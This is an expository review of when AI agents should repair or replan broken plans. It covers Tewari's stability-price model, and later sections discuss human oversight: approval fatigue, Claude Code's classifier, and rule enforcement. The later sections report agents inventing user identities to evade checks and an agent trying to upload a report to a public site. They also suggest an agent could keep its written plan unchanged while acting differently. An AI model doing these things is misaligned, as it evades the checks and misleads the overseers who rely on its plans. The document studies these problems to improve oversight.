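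| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | Replaces it as planned, so the thinking was wasted |
| There is a spare tube on site, and it is worse | No | Loses nothing |
| The spare is slightly better, and choosing would be easy | No | Misses a worthwhile improvement |
| The spare is slightly better, but choosing would hold up other work | No | Does better by carrying on |

A more sensitive override would catch more improvements but waste more time on deliberation. Bratman and colleagues say that no design can avoid both missing improvements and wasting time. An override that let an option through only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change would make the deliberation unnecessary.

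The override therefore has to take little computation and be somewhat crude, and the 1988 outline doesn't specify what rules it should use. Cariani reviews attempts to supply them in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. One early program let an option through if it was worth a set number of points more than the current goal, which works only for tasks that have points. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would work for any task, but it would require most of the deliberation the agent was trying to avoid.

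Cariani proposes that the agent reconsider when a conflicting option is much better in one respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. For the delivery robot, this could be arrival time. If the navigation software already estimates how long each route takes, the robot could reconsider its plan whenever another route would save ten minutes, and only then take benches and promises into account.

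### Bold and cautious agents

The program with the points rule ran in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles while holes and obstacles appear and disappear. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to test how often an agent should reconsider. Their *bold* agents finished each plan before making another, and their *cautious* agents reconsidered at every step. Other agents reconsidered after a fixed number of steps.

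According to Cariani, bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how long planning took, and slower planning favoured the bold agents, since a cautious agent spends that time repeatedly.

*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (Pollack, 1994) repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent had to manage fuel and could earn more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment covered 14 levels of persistence and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most persistent agents scored higher than the least persistent ones, and the difference was statistically significant at nine of the 11 rates. At the slowest rate, the scores varied too much to tell the agents apart, and at the fastest,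 both kinds failed at nearly everything.

The advantage of persistence grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But it also completes only a small share of the possible tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity does more harm.

Sticking to a plan never became a disadvantage in Pollack's experiment, but bold agents did worse than cautious ones in Kinny and Georgeff's fastest-changing worlds. This may be because Pollack's filter let important options through, while Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents ignored everything until they had finished their plans.

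Cariani argues that a fixed schedule is a poor rule in any case, because the need to reconsider depends on what has changed. Martijn Schut and colleagues tried a rule that takes some account of this. Their agent keeps its current target if

average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes > distance to the current target

With an average distance of 10 and a target four steps away, the agent carries on if two new holes have appeared (5 > 4) and reconsiders if five have (2 < 4). The calculation takes very little computation, but Cariani points out that it leaves out how much each hole is worth and whether any of the new ones are nearby.

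In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), a language-model agent replans when its partner's behaviour contradicts what it had inferred about that partner. It usually replanned fewer than ten times per episode, but earned about as much reward as agents that replanned every ten steps or whenever a language model advised it. Those agents typically replanned tens of times per episode, and sometimes more than a hundred.

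*PilotRL* (2025) found that a small model following instructions in a simulated grid world did best when it updated its plan at every step. When it updated every five steps instead, its success rate fell by 14.96%, and it needed 24.5 steps on average, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two. However, the model had been trained with updates at every step, not on the less frequent schedules.

The two results are compatible if the value of replanning depends on how quickly a plan goes out of date and how good the new one is likely to be. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) explains that an old plan becomes less useful as the agent acts and its surroundings change, but that frequent replanning with an imperfect planner can make the agent backtrack or switch back and forth between subgoals.

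### The damage at which replanning becomes better

Tewari models how an agent chooses a response after reopening a broken plan. The model uses the *damaged share* of the plan, *d*, which is the fraction of the *n* remaining actions that have failed or depend on a failed action. If 6 of 30 remaining actions are affected, *d* is 0.2.

The three responses have these values:

- **Repair:** *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*_R(*d*) − σ*n*δ_R(*d*)
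- **Replan:** *V* − *c*_P − σ*n*δ_P
- **Stop:** *W*

*V* is the value of completing the best plan available after the disruption, and Δ(*d*) is how much worse the repaired plan is. Repairing and replanning have costs *c*_R(*d*) and *c*_P, and cause plan distances, per remaining action, of δ_R(*d*) and δ_P. The *stability price*, σ, is the penalty per unit of plan distance. *W* is the value the agent can get by stopping, for example by handing the job to a person.

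Subtracting the value of replanning from the value of repair gives

φ(*d*) = *c*_P − *c*_R(*d*) − Δ(*d*) + σ*n*[δ_P − δ_R(*d*)]

Repair is better when φ is positive. If nothing is damaged, repair takes no work and changes nothing, so φ starts above zero. As the damage grows, repair takes more work, gives a worse plan and changes more actions, so φ falls steadily. It can cross zero only once, and the level of damage at which it does is the threshold. The agent should repair below the threshold and replan above it, provided that the better of the two is worth more than stopping.

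Tewari's baseline example has 30 remaining actions, *V* = 40 and a replanning cost of 3. Repair costs 6*d*^1.2 and the loss of quality is 8*d*^1.5. With no stability price, the comparison looks like this:

| Damaged share | Cost of repair | Loss of quality | Total for repair | Total for replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.59 | 3 |
| 0.32 | 1.53 | 1.45 | 2.98 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 2.83 | 5.44 | 3 |

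The threshold is therefore just above 0.32, or about 10 of the 30 actions.

This version assumes that repair and replanning always succeed. Tewari also considers the case where a failed repair leads to replanning and failed replanning leads to stopping. Suppose stopping is worth 30, repair is reliable and replanning fails 10% of the time. The risk of failure lowers the expected value of replanning by 0.1 × (40 − 30) = 1, which raises the threshold to about 0.40. An unreliable planner is therefore a reason to repair, even if planning is quick.

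### Putting a price on change

The stability price represents the full burden that a change places on other people and agents, including the work of reviewing it. In the baseline example, replanning produces a plan distance of 24, equivalent to replacing 12 actions with different ones. Repair produces a distance of 7.5*d*, which is 3.75 when half the plan is damaged.

At that level of damage, repair is worse by 2.44 before the stability price, but it changes the plan by 20.25 fewer units. It therefore becomes the better choice once each unit costs 2.44/20.25, or about 0.12. The general formula is

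σ* = [Δ(*d*) + *c*_R(*d*) − *c*_P] / (*n*[δ_P − δ_R(*d*)])

Raising the price first makes the agent repair more and eventually stops it from replanning at all. If stopping is worth 30, the baseline figures give these policies:

| Stability price | Repair up to a damaged share of | Above that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | Replan |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | Replan |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | Replan |
| 0.30 | 0.69 | Stop |

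In the last row, replanning is worth 37 − 0.30 × 24 = 29.8, slightly less than stopping. The new plan might be excellent, but the disturbance it causes outweighs its advantage over handing the job to somebody else.

Some of the work created by revising a plan doesn't grow with the number of changes. For example, a supervisor may have to reread the whole plan after any revision. Repair and replanning add the same amount of this work, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it makes continuing and stopping more attractive.

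### How one failure spreads

The damaged share depends on how the actions are connected as well as on how many fail. If every action needs the one before it, a failure near the start affects almost everything. If a plan consists of separate errands, a failure affects only one of them. When one action fails at random, the average number affected, including the failed action, is

1 + *R*/*n*

*R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly. A chain of 30 actions has 435 such pairs, so a failure affects 1 + 435/30 = 15.5 actions on average. If the 30 actions form five separate chains of six, there are 75 such pairs and the average falls to 3.5.

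With the baseline figures and no stability penalty, the agent should repair any single failure in the five short chains, because the failure affects at most six of the 30 actions. In the long chain, it should repair only if the failure is among the last nine actions. Tewari therefore recommends rewarding planners for keeping dependencies few where the goal allows. The delivery robot can do little to reduce its dependencies, because it has to reach the lift before riding it.

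Counting every dependent action can greatly exaggerate the damage. With corridor A blocked, the robot's first two actions fail and the other three depend on them, so the damaged share is 1 and the model favours replanning. Yet two moves through corridor B restore everything from the lift onwards. Tewari acknowledges that the count is only an upper limit when another action can have the same effect as the failed one. But the agent may have to search for a substitute to find out whether one exists, and that search is already part of repair.

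### When to find out how bad the damage is

An agent may know that something has failed without knowing how much of the plan is affected. It can investigate first, for example by simulating the remaining steps or testing its tools, but this also takes time and computation.

Suppose the baseline agent thinks the damaged share is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and there is no stability penalty. Repair would be worth 39.37 in the mild case and 34.56 in the severe one, an average of 36.96. Replanning is worth 37 in both. An agent that investigates first can repair in the mild case and replan in the severe one, for an average of 38.18. Investigating is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the value by less than 1.18.

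Investigating is useful only when the result could change what the agent does. If the damaged share could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the uncertainty would be just as wide, but investigating would be pointless because replanning is better throughout that range. When failures are nearly always severe, "always replan" is a good rule.

Retrying a failed tool is often an easy way to investigate, because it helps distinguish a passing fault from a lasting one. The example assumes that investigating gives the right answer, but the agents in STT-Arena sometimes noticed a failure and misunderstood its cause. A wrong diagnosis wastes the effort spent on it and can lead to the wrong response.

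### When small repairs add up

Over a long task, disruptions may make a plan less efficient without making it fail. Each stage takes a little more effort because the plan no longer quite fits the situation. Revising the plan also takes effort, so the agent should tolerate small mismatches and keep following a plan that it would no longer choose if it were starting now.

A version of Tewari's model with two periods left shows how much mismatch to tolerate before revising a plan. Suppose a revision costs 6. If no further disruptions are coming, revising now is worthwhile when the mismatch costs more than 3 per period. If there is a 50% chance that a new disruption will spoil the plan before the last period, the revision may help for only one period instead of two, and the break-even point rises to 4. In general, the break-even point is κ/(2 − *p*), where κ is the cost of revising and *p* is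 the probability of a new disruption.

More frequent disruptions therefore make the agent more patient. Tewari found the same pattern in 22 of 25 randomly chosen versions of a longer model. Kinny and Georgeff found that fast change favours cautious agents, which reconsider their plans often, but changes in their Tileworld experiments can bring something better to do. In Tewari's model, changes only make the current plan worse, so the agent misses no opportunities by waiting.

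Repairs can also leave a plan with several detours and exceptions, which may make it harder to follow and to change again. Tewari calls this *patch debt*, by analogy with software that programmers have patched too often, and assumes that it grows with each repair since the last fresh plan.

In one example, each repair adds 0.09 to the cost of every later period, and a fresh plan costs up to 3.45 more than a repair. Ignoring discounting and later disruptions, a fresh plan in place of a second repair saves 0.18 per period and recovers its extra cost in about 19 periods. In place of a sixth repair, it saves 0.54 per period and recovers the extra cost in about six. The agent eventually does better to start again, even though each repair may look sensible when the agent makes it.

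This result depends on the debt growing large enough. If the debt levels off early, the agent can keep repairing forever. A repair can also simplify a plan by removing old detours, which would reduce the debt. Tewari assumes that debt accumulates and doesn't measure it in any real plan.

### If planning becomes nearly free

Language models can write a new plan quickly, and the cost may continue to fall. In Tewari's model, if replanning costs nothing and the stability price is zero, the threshold for replanning falls to zero and the agent should replan after every disruption, however small. Lower replanning costs also raise the stability price needed to justify repair, from 0.12 to 0.27 in the baseline example with half the plan damaged.

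Tewari concludes that, as planning requires fewer resources, the only reason left to keep a plan will be that other people rely on it. Cushing and Kambhampati had made a similar argument without a formal model. A designer who sets no penalty for changing plans may therefore get an agent that constantly rewrites them, each time for a good reason, and makes it hard for everyone who relies on them to keep up.

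The conclusion is too strong for planners that make mistakes. If replanning uses no resources but still fails 10% of the time, and stopping is worth 30, a reliable repair is better up to a damaged share of about 0.14, even if nobody else relies on the plan. The old plan has value because its undamaged parts are known to work. This advantage depends on how good the agent's checks are, since an agent that could detect a bad new plan in time could try again without penalty. Tewari also notes that if small repairs use no resources either, the agent has no reason to replan after minor damage.

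### Assumptions that could change the answer

The stability weight is the hardest quantity to justify, because the designer sets it by hand. It also penalizes plan distance, which can be a poor measure of what people rely on. If the delivery robot's penalty is 1 per minute, with no separate penalty for a broken promise, a stability weight above 7.5 would make it choose plan B over plan D and arrive late, because plan B changes fewer actions. Listing the promised time separately avoids this.

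The model also assumes that repair never changes more of a plan than replanning does. This was false for Lama in Saetti and Scala's Termes tests, where its repaired plans were further from the old ones than its plans from scratch. The assumption may matter less for language models that read the old plan before rewriting it, because they tend to copy most of it. Repair and replanning may then differ so little in plan distance that the weight given to stability barely affects the choice.

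In the baseline example, even a plan with a damaged share of 1 has a repair distance of only 7.5, equivalent to changing about four of its 30 actions. That is realistic if most of the dependent actions still work once the failed ones are replaced, but not if they have to change too. With a stability price of 0.7 and stopping worth only 20, this low distance leads the agent to repair a plan in which every action is affected.

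Another assumption is that a tiny repair takes almost no computation. This is reasonable for a classical planner that searches only the damaged area, but a language model may have to read the whole plan to change one line, and in the itinerary tests editing used far more tokens than replanning. If even the smallest repair takes more computation than replanning, and there is no penalty for changing the plan, then there is no threshold and replanning is always better.

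To use the model, an agent also needs numbers that many agents don't have. It can log the resources that repair and replanning use, but to measure the difference in quality it has to occasionally try both on the same disruption. Calculating the damaged share requires a record of the dependencies between actions, which prose plans lack.

Tewari checked the mathematics extensively, including about 1.6 million calculations of the basic model, and found no errors. These checks confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real agents. Tewari fitted none of the figures to data, ran no new experiments with agents, and placed the itinerary test results on the model's chart by eye. A proper test would estimate the costs and the threshold from some of an agent's disruptions, then check whether they predict the better response to new ones.

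## What changing plans does to predictability and human oversight

The stability price in Tewari's model includes the work of reviewing a changed plan, but Tewari doesn't measure how much work that is. Time may also not be the main problem. If an agent revises its plan often enough, the people supervising it may stop noticing what it is about to do. The argument has four steps:

1. A person approves the agent's plan, or watches the agent with that plan in mind.
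2. The agent revises the plan, so the person's review no longer covers what the agent will do.
3. Reading each revision takes attention.
4. After enough revisions, the person misses an important change or approves it without reading.

Suppose a supervisor approves the delivery robot's original route after checking that nobody is working in corridor A or near the lift. If the robot switches to the ramp, somebody has to check the ramp too. That's easy to do once, but if the robot changes its route ten times a day, the supervisor may start approving changes after a glance.

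The second step is almost true by definition, although part of a review can still apply after the plan is revised. If the supervisor has checked that bench 5 is a safe place for the handover, changing the corridor doesn't invalidate that check. The other steps are claims about how people behave, so they need evidence from people.

According to Saetti and Scala, Fox and colleagues claim that stable plans reduce the cognitive load on human observers because the agent's behaviour stays coherent and consistent. Saetti and Scala add that stability matters when people have already put considerable effort into validating a plan. This is plausible, but the experiments in both papers compare planning programs and don't measure cognitive load.

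### People who work to changing schedules

Manufacturing researchers call frequent changes to a production plan *schedule nervousness*. They have studied it for decades, though much of the earlier work relied on experiments, with few observations of real factories. Shops and restaurants provide better data on how changes affect people, because their tills record what each employee does.

Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou analysed about 1.4 million transactions from 25 restaurants in one American chain in *Call to Duty* (2021). The restaurants gave servers their shifts a week ahead, according to Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*, but managers could adjust them later. Servers sometimes had about two days' notice of a shift, and sometimes a manager asked them to stay longer after the shift had begun.

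Changing shifts at short notice had no effect on servers' sales efforts, but when managers extended a shift without notice, the average bill fell by 4.4%, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue*. A simple count of changed shifts would not distinguish the changes servers could prepare for from those they couldn't.

*Predictability*, or how well people can tell in advance what will happen, is therefore different from stability. Lu, Du and Peng (2022) make a similar distinction in *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity*. A manager can make an irregular schedule predictable by announcing it early, but it may still be hard to live with because sleep and family life tend to follow a routine.

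Lu and colleagues studied 126 supermarket cashiers and more than 1.2 million shopping baskets. Working the same hours of the day raised the number of items a cashier scanned per second by 0.95% on average, and working the same days of the week raised it by 1.63%. For newly hired cashiers, the gains were 3.39% and 7.93%. Supervisors who are new to an agent might likewise benefit most from regular behaviour, but nobody has tested this.

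Neither study assigned schedules at random, so differences between shifts or workers could explain part of the results, though Lu and colleagues controlled for many of them. Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised experiment in 28 Gap stores and found that a package of scheduling practices raised productivity by 5.1%. The package combined several changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from schedule stability.

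These results are more relevant to the technician waiting at bench 5 than to the supervisor, because the technician works around the robot's plan much as a server works around a shift. The supervisor reads the plan to find mistakes, and a small drop in sales or scanning speed is weak evidence of whether somebody would notice a dangerous change.

### What people notice when they approve a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plan approval directly. Its 248 participants, recruited online, worked on six everyday tasks with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo in a simulation. About half could edit the assistant's plan before the assistant began to carry it out. Separately, about half could check and correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan. This made four groups of about 60 people.

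Participants also said whether they trusted the plan to give the right result. He and colleagues counted trust as *calibrated* if someone trusted a plan with a perfect quality score or distrusted any other plan. For the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions, their figures work out as follows:

| Task | Plan quality (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
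|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Most participants trusted every plan, including the currency plan, which never worked. It put two transactions into a single step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Participants had learned in a tutorial that each main step could contain only one action, but most still missed the problem.

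Across all four groups, people's trust in the three imperfect plans was calibrated only 3% to 27% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate how badly people judged the plans. Trusting the credit card plan was reasonable because it gave the right result 78% of the time, even though it was imperfect on the researchers' scale.

Letting people edit the plans raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but it made all three perfect plans worse. For example, the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Taking part in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. This is some evidence for the third step of the argument, since reviewing even one plan per task took noticeable effort.

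*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a working interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. The user and the agent agree on a plan before the agent starts, the user can take over the browser at any time, and the agent needs approval for actions that it can't undo. Twelve people each tried it for an hour, running three tasks at once.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report what appears to be the same study in more detail. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got the wrong result in:

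- one of nine attempts to put a particular pizza in an online basket
- five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site
- ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes

One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. Participants also found the log long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Going back would presumably be harder if the plan had changed in the meantime, but the researchers didn't test this.

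### What repeated approval does to attention

The best data on repeated approval comes from coding agents, because many of them ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

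Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the closest evidence for the fourth step of the argument. Part of the drop could come from differences between testers, since people who approve requests quickly may see more of them. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

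Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than shell commands because they see fewer of them, or because plans are easier to judge. The data don't show which explanation is right. If it's the first, an agent that asked for approval after every revision could make users less careful. Users may also reject a plan because they want something else, even if they haven't found a mistake in it.

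Experienced users rely less on approval and more on interruption. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns (rounds of work by the agent).

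*SWE-chat* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real coding sessions. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%. Users corrected the agent after it had finished a turn even more often than they interrupted it. Much of the supervision therefore depends on users noticing that something has gone wrong. Frequent plan changes could make that harder, because problems are easier to notice when users know what the agent should be doing.

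None of these studies varied plan stability. The study by He and colleagues varied who could edit the plan and the actions, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the display in their later studies, and Anthropic's figures compare people who had seen different numbers of requests. A direct test would give two groups of supervisors the same tasks and the same disruptions. The agent would repair its plan for one group and replan from scratch for the other. The researchers would then insert the same harmful change into both sets of revisions and count how many people in each group caught it.

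### When a stable plan is a poor guide

Even if revisions tire people out, a plan that never changes can be bad from the start. The currency plan in the study by He and colleagues stayed the same throughout, and it failed every time when participants couldn't edit it. A supervisor who sees no changes may also assume all is well when the agent has merely failed to notice a problem.

The size of a revision can also be a poor guide to its risk. In a case Anthropic describes, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Replacing one upload with another gives a plan distance of only 2, while sending the delivery robot through corridor B instead of corridor A gives a distance of 4. But the new upload could have leaked confidential information, and a supervisor who only has time to read the large revisions would miss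 it.

An agent can also change its plan often and stay predictable if it follows a rule that people know. CASPER's satellite, for example, moved on to the next listed target when it found no fresh lava. The ground team couldn't know which targets the satellite would photograph, but they knew how it would decide. Likewise, someone who knows that the delivery robot always takes the ramp when corridor A is blocked could predict its route by looking at the corridor.

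This favours simple rules for revising a plan over a language model's judgement, at least where the likely disruptions are known. But a rule is only useful to a supervisor who can remember it and see what triggers it. If the robot's sensor detects a blockage that the supervisor can't see, the switch to the ramp will still surprise the supervisor.

The studies described here offer little evidence about whether people can learn such rules. In a questionnaire, He and colleagues asked participants how understandable and predictable the assistant seemed. The average score was 3.3 out of 5, and taking part in planning or execution made no significant difference. But the researchers didn't ask participants to predict what the assistant would do next, so the scores reflect only their impressions.

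The oversight argument is weakest when an agent doesn't follow its written plan. In the Japan trip example, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of the results were correct when it ran automatically. This rose to 22% or 23% when people could correct individual actions, but editing the plan beforehand didn't help. Approving a plan protects people only to the extent that the agent follows it, and the agent's behaviour may change even when the written plan doesn't. Some newer coding agents no longer show a task list by default, so users have even less to check the agent's actions against.

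### Showing what has changed

One remedy is to show the supervisor what changed between the old plan and the new one, which should take less reading than the whole plan, particularly after a small repair. None of the studies above tested this with plans, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested other ways of making an agent's work easier to check.

Twelve people first received three kinds of summary of finished tasks. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

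The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely improved (0.18), and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The extra confidence is still worrying, because a neat list of plan changes might also reassure people who have missed an error.

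These results suggest listing the requirements that a revision affects as well as the steps it changes. For the delivery robot, a list of changed steps for plan B would include "corridor B instead of corridor A" twice. A notice that reads "arrives at 10:10 instead of 10:00" would be more useful.

### Asking again only when it matters

Another remedy is to ask for renewed approval only when a change would have serious consequences. People would see fewer requests, and each would be more likely to deserve attention. However, it is hard to decide which changes qualify.

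Claude Code's auto mode relies on a *classifier*, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. In the test where people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

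These are good results for dangerous commands, but other kinds of changes can be consequential too. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions isn't designed to flag the robot going to bench 2 while the technician waits at bench 5. The designer could add a rule that the robot must ask the technician before changing the bench or the time. Plan B would then need approval and plan D wouldn't, even though it changes more actions. Like any list of promises, this rule fails when somebody has relied on the plan without telling anyone.

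Other systems try to judge more precisely when to ask for approval. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares ways of approving a coding agent's commands according to their consequences. In its test setup, the software rolls back a blocked command and gives the agent the reason for the block. One system in the comparison blocks nothing but gives the agent a summary of what changed after every command, along with tools to inspect and revert the changes.

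*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that records which commands the user approves or rejects and how they correct its plans, then uses this history to decide when to ask for help. A controlled study of whether this reduces the burden of interruptions is still to come. Anthropic's figures point to a possible problem. If people approve most dangerous commands without noticing the danger, an agent that learns from their approvals could stop asking about those commands.

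### Charging for changes

A designer can also reduce the number of revisions by penalizing them, as Tewari's stability price does. Lu and colleagues describe a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019 that would have applied a similar penalty to work schedules by requiring employers to offer extra pay for last-minute changes. Employers could still have changed shifts, but they would have had a reason to do so earlier or less often.

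The bill's penalty depends on when the plan changes, whereas the stability penalty depends on how many actions change. The restaurant results support basing the penalty on timing, at least for people who work around a plan. Rerouting the robot an hour before it leaves might not inconvenience the technician, while the same change at 9:55 could mean a wasted walk. For a supervisor who rereads the whole plan after each revision, a fixed penalty per revision might work better than either, because it would encourage the agent to combine small changes.

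Any of these penalties could also discourage a revision that the agent ought to make. A designer could waive the penalty when the old plan has become unsafe, but the agent would have to recognise that it was unsafe. If the penalty applies only to changes in the written plan, an agent trained to avoid it might leave the text unchanged and do something else, so the penalty should also depend on the agent's actions.

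### What happens after a system blocks an action

Software that enforces safety rules also creates a need for new plans, because blocking an action leaves a step of the plan undone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for language-model agents. Most of the enforcement systems it describes block the action or abort the task. One of these systems, AgentSpec, lets the designer choose whether to block an action, log it or redirect the agent.

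Only one system in the review, Agent-C, produced replacements that complied with the rules, and it could replace only one action at a time. It checks each tool call as the model writes it and steers the model towards a call that the rules allow. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Agents often respond badly to being blocked. In one study of customer-service tasks, software that checked the agents' actions stopped up to 94% of unsafe ones, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identities to get past a check, and others found a different unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues call this the *verifier tax*. They note that the evidence comes from a single study and rate its certainty as very low.

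If the rules were part of its problem description, a classical planner would reject any plan that broke them, but that description is hard to write correctly. On one test that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated ordinary language into valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones may do better, but a mistranslated rule could still let a bad plan pass, as with HALO's checker.

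The review may also have missed relevant systems. One person did the original screening in May 2026, and a repeat search in September found ten earlier studies that seemed to qualify but weren't among the 38.

When an action is blocked, the language model usually has to find an alternative itself. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude responds to a block by either looking for a safer approach or asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code resumes asking for manual approval. By then Claude may have changed its approach many times, and the user has to judge its next action without having reviewed any of those changes.
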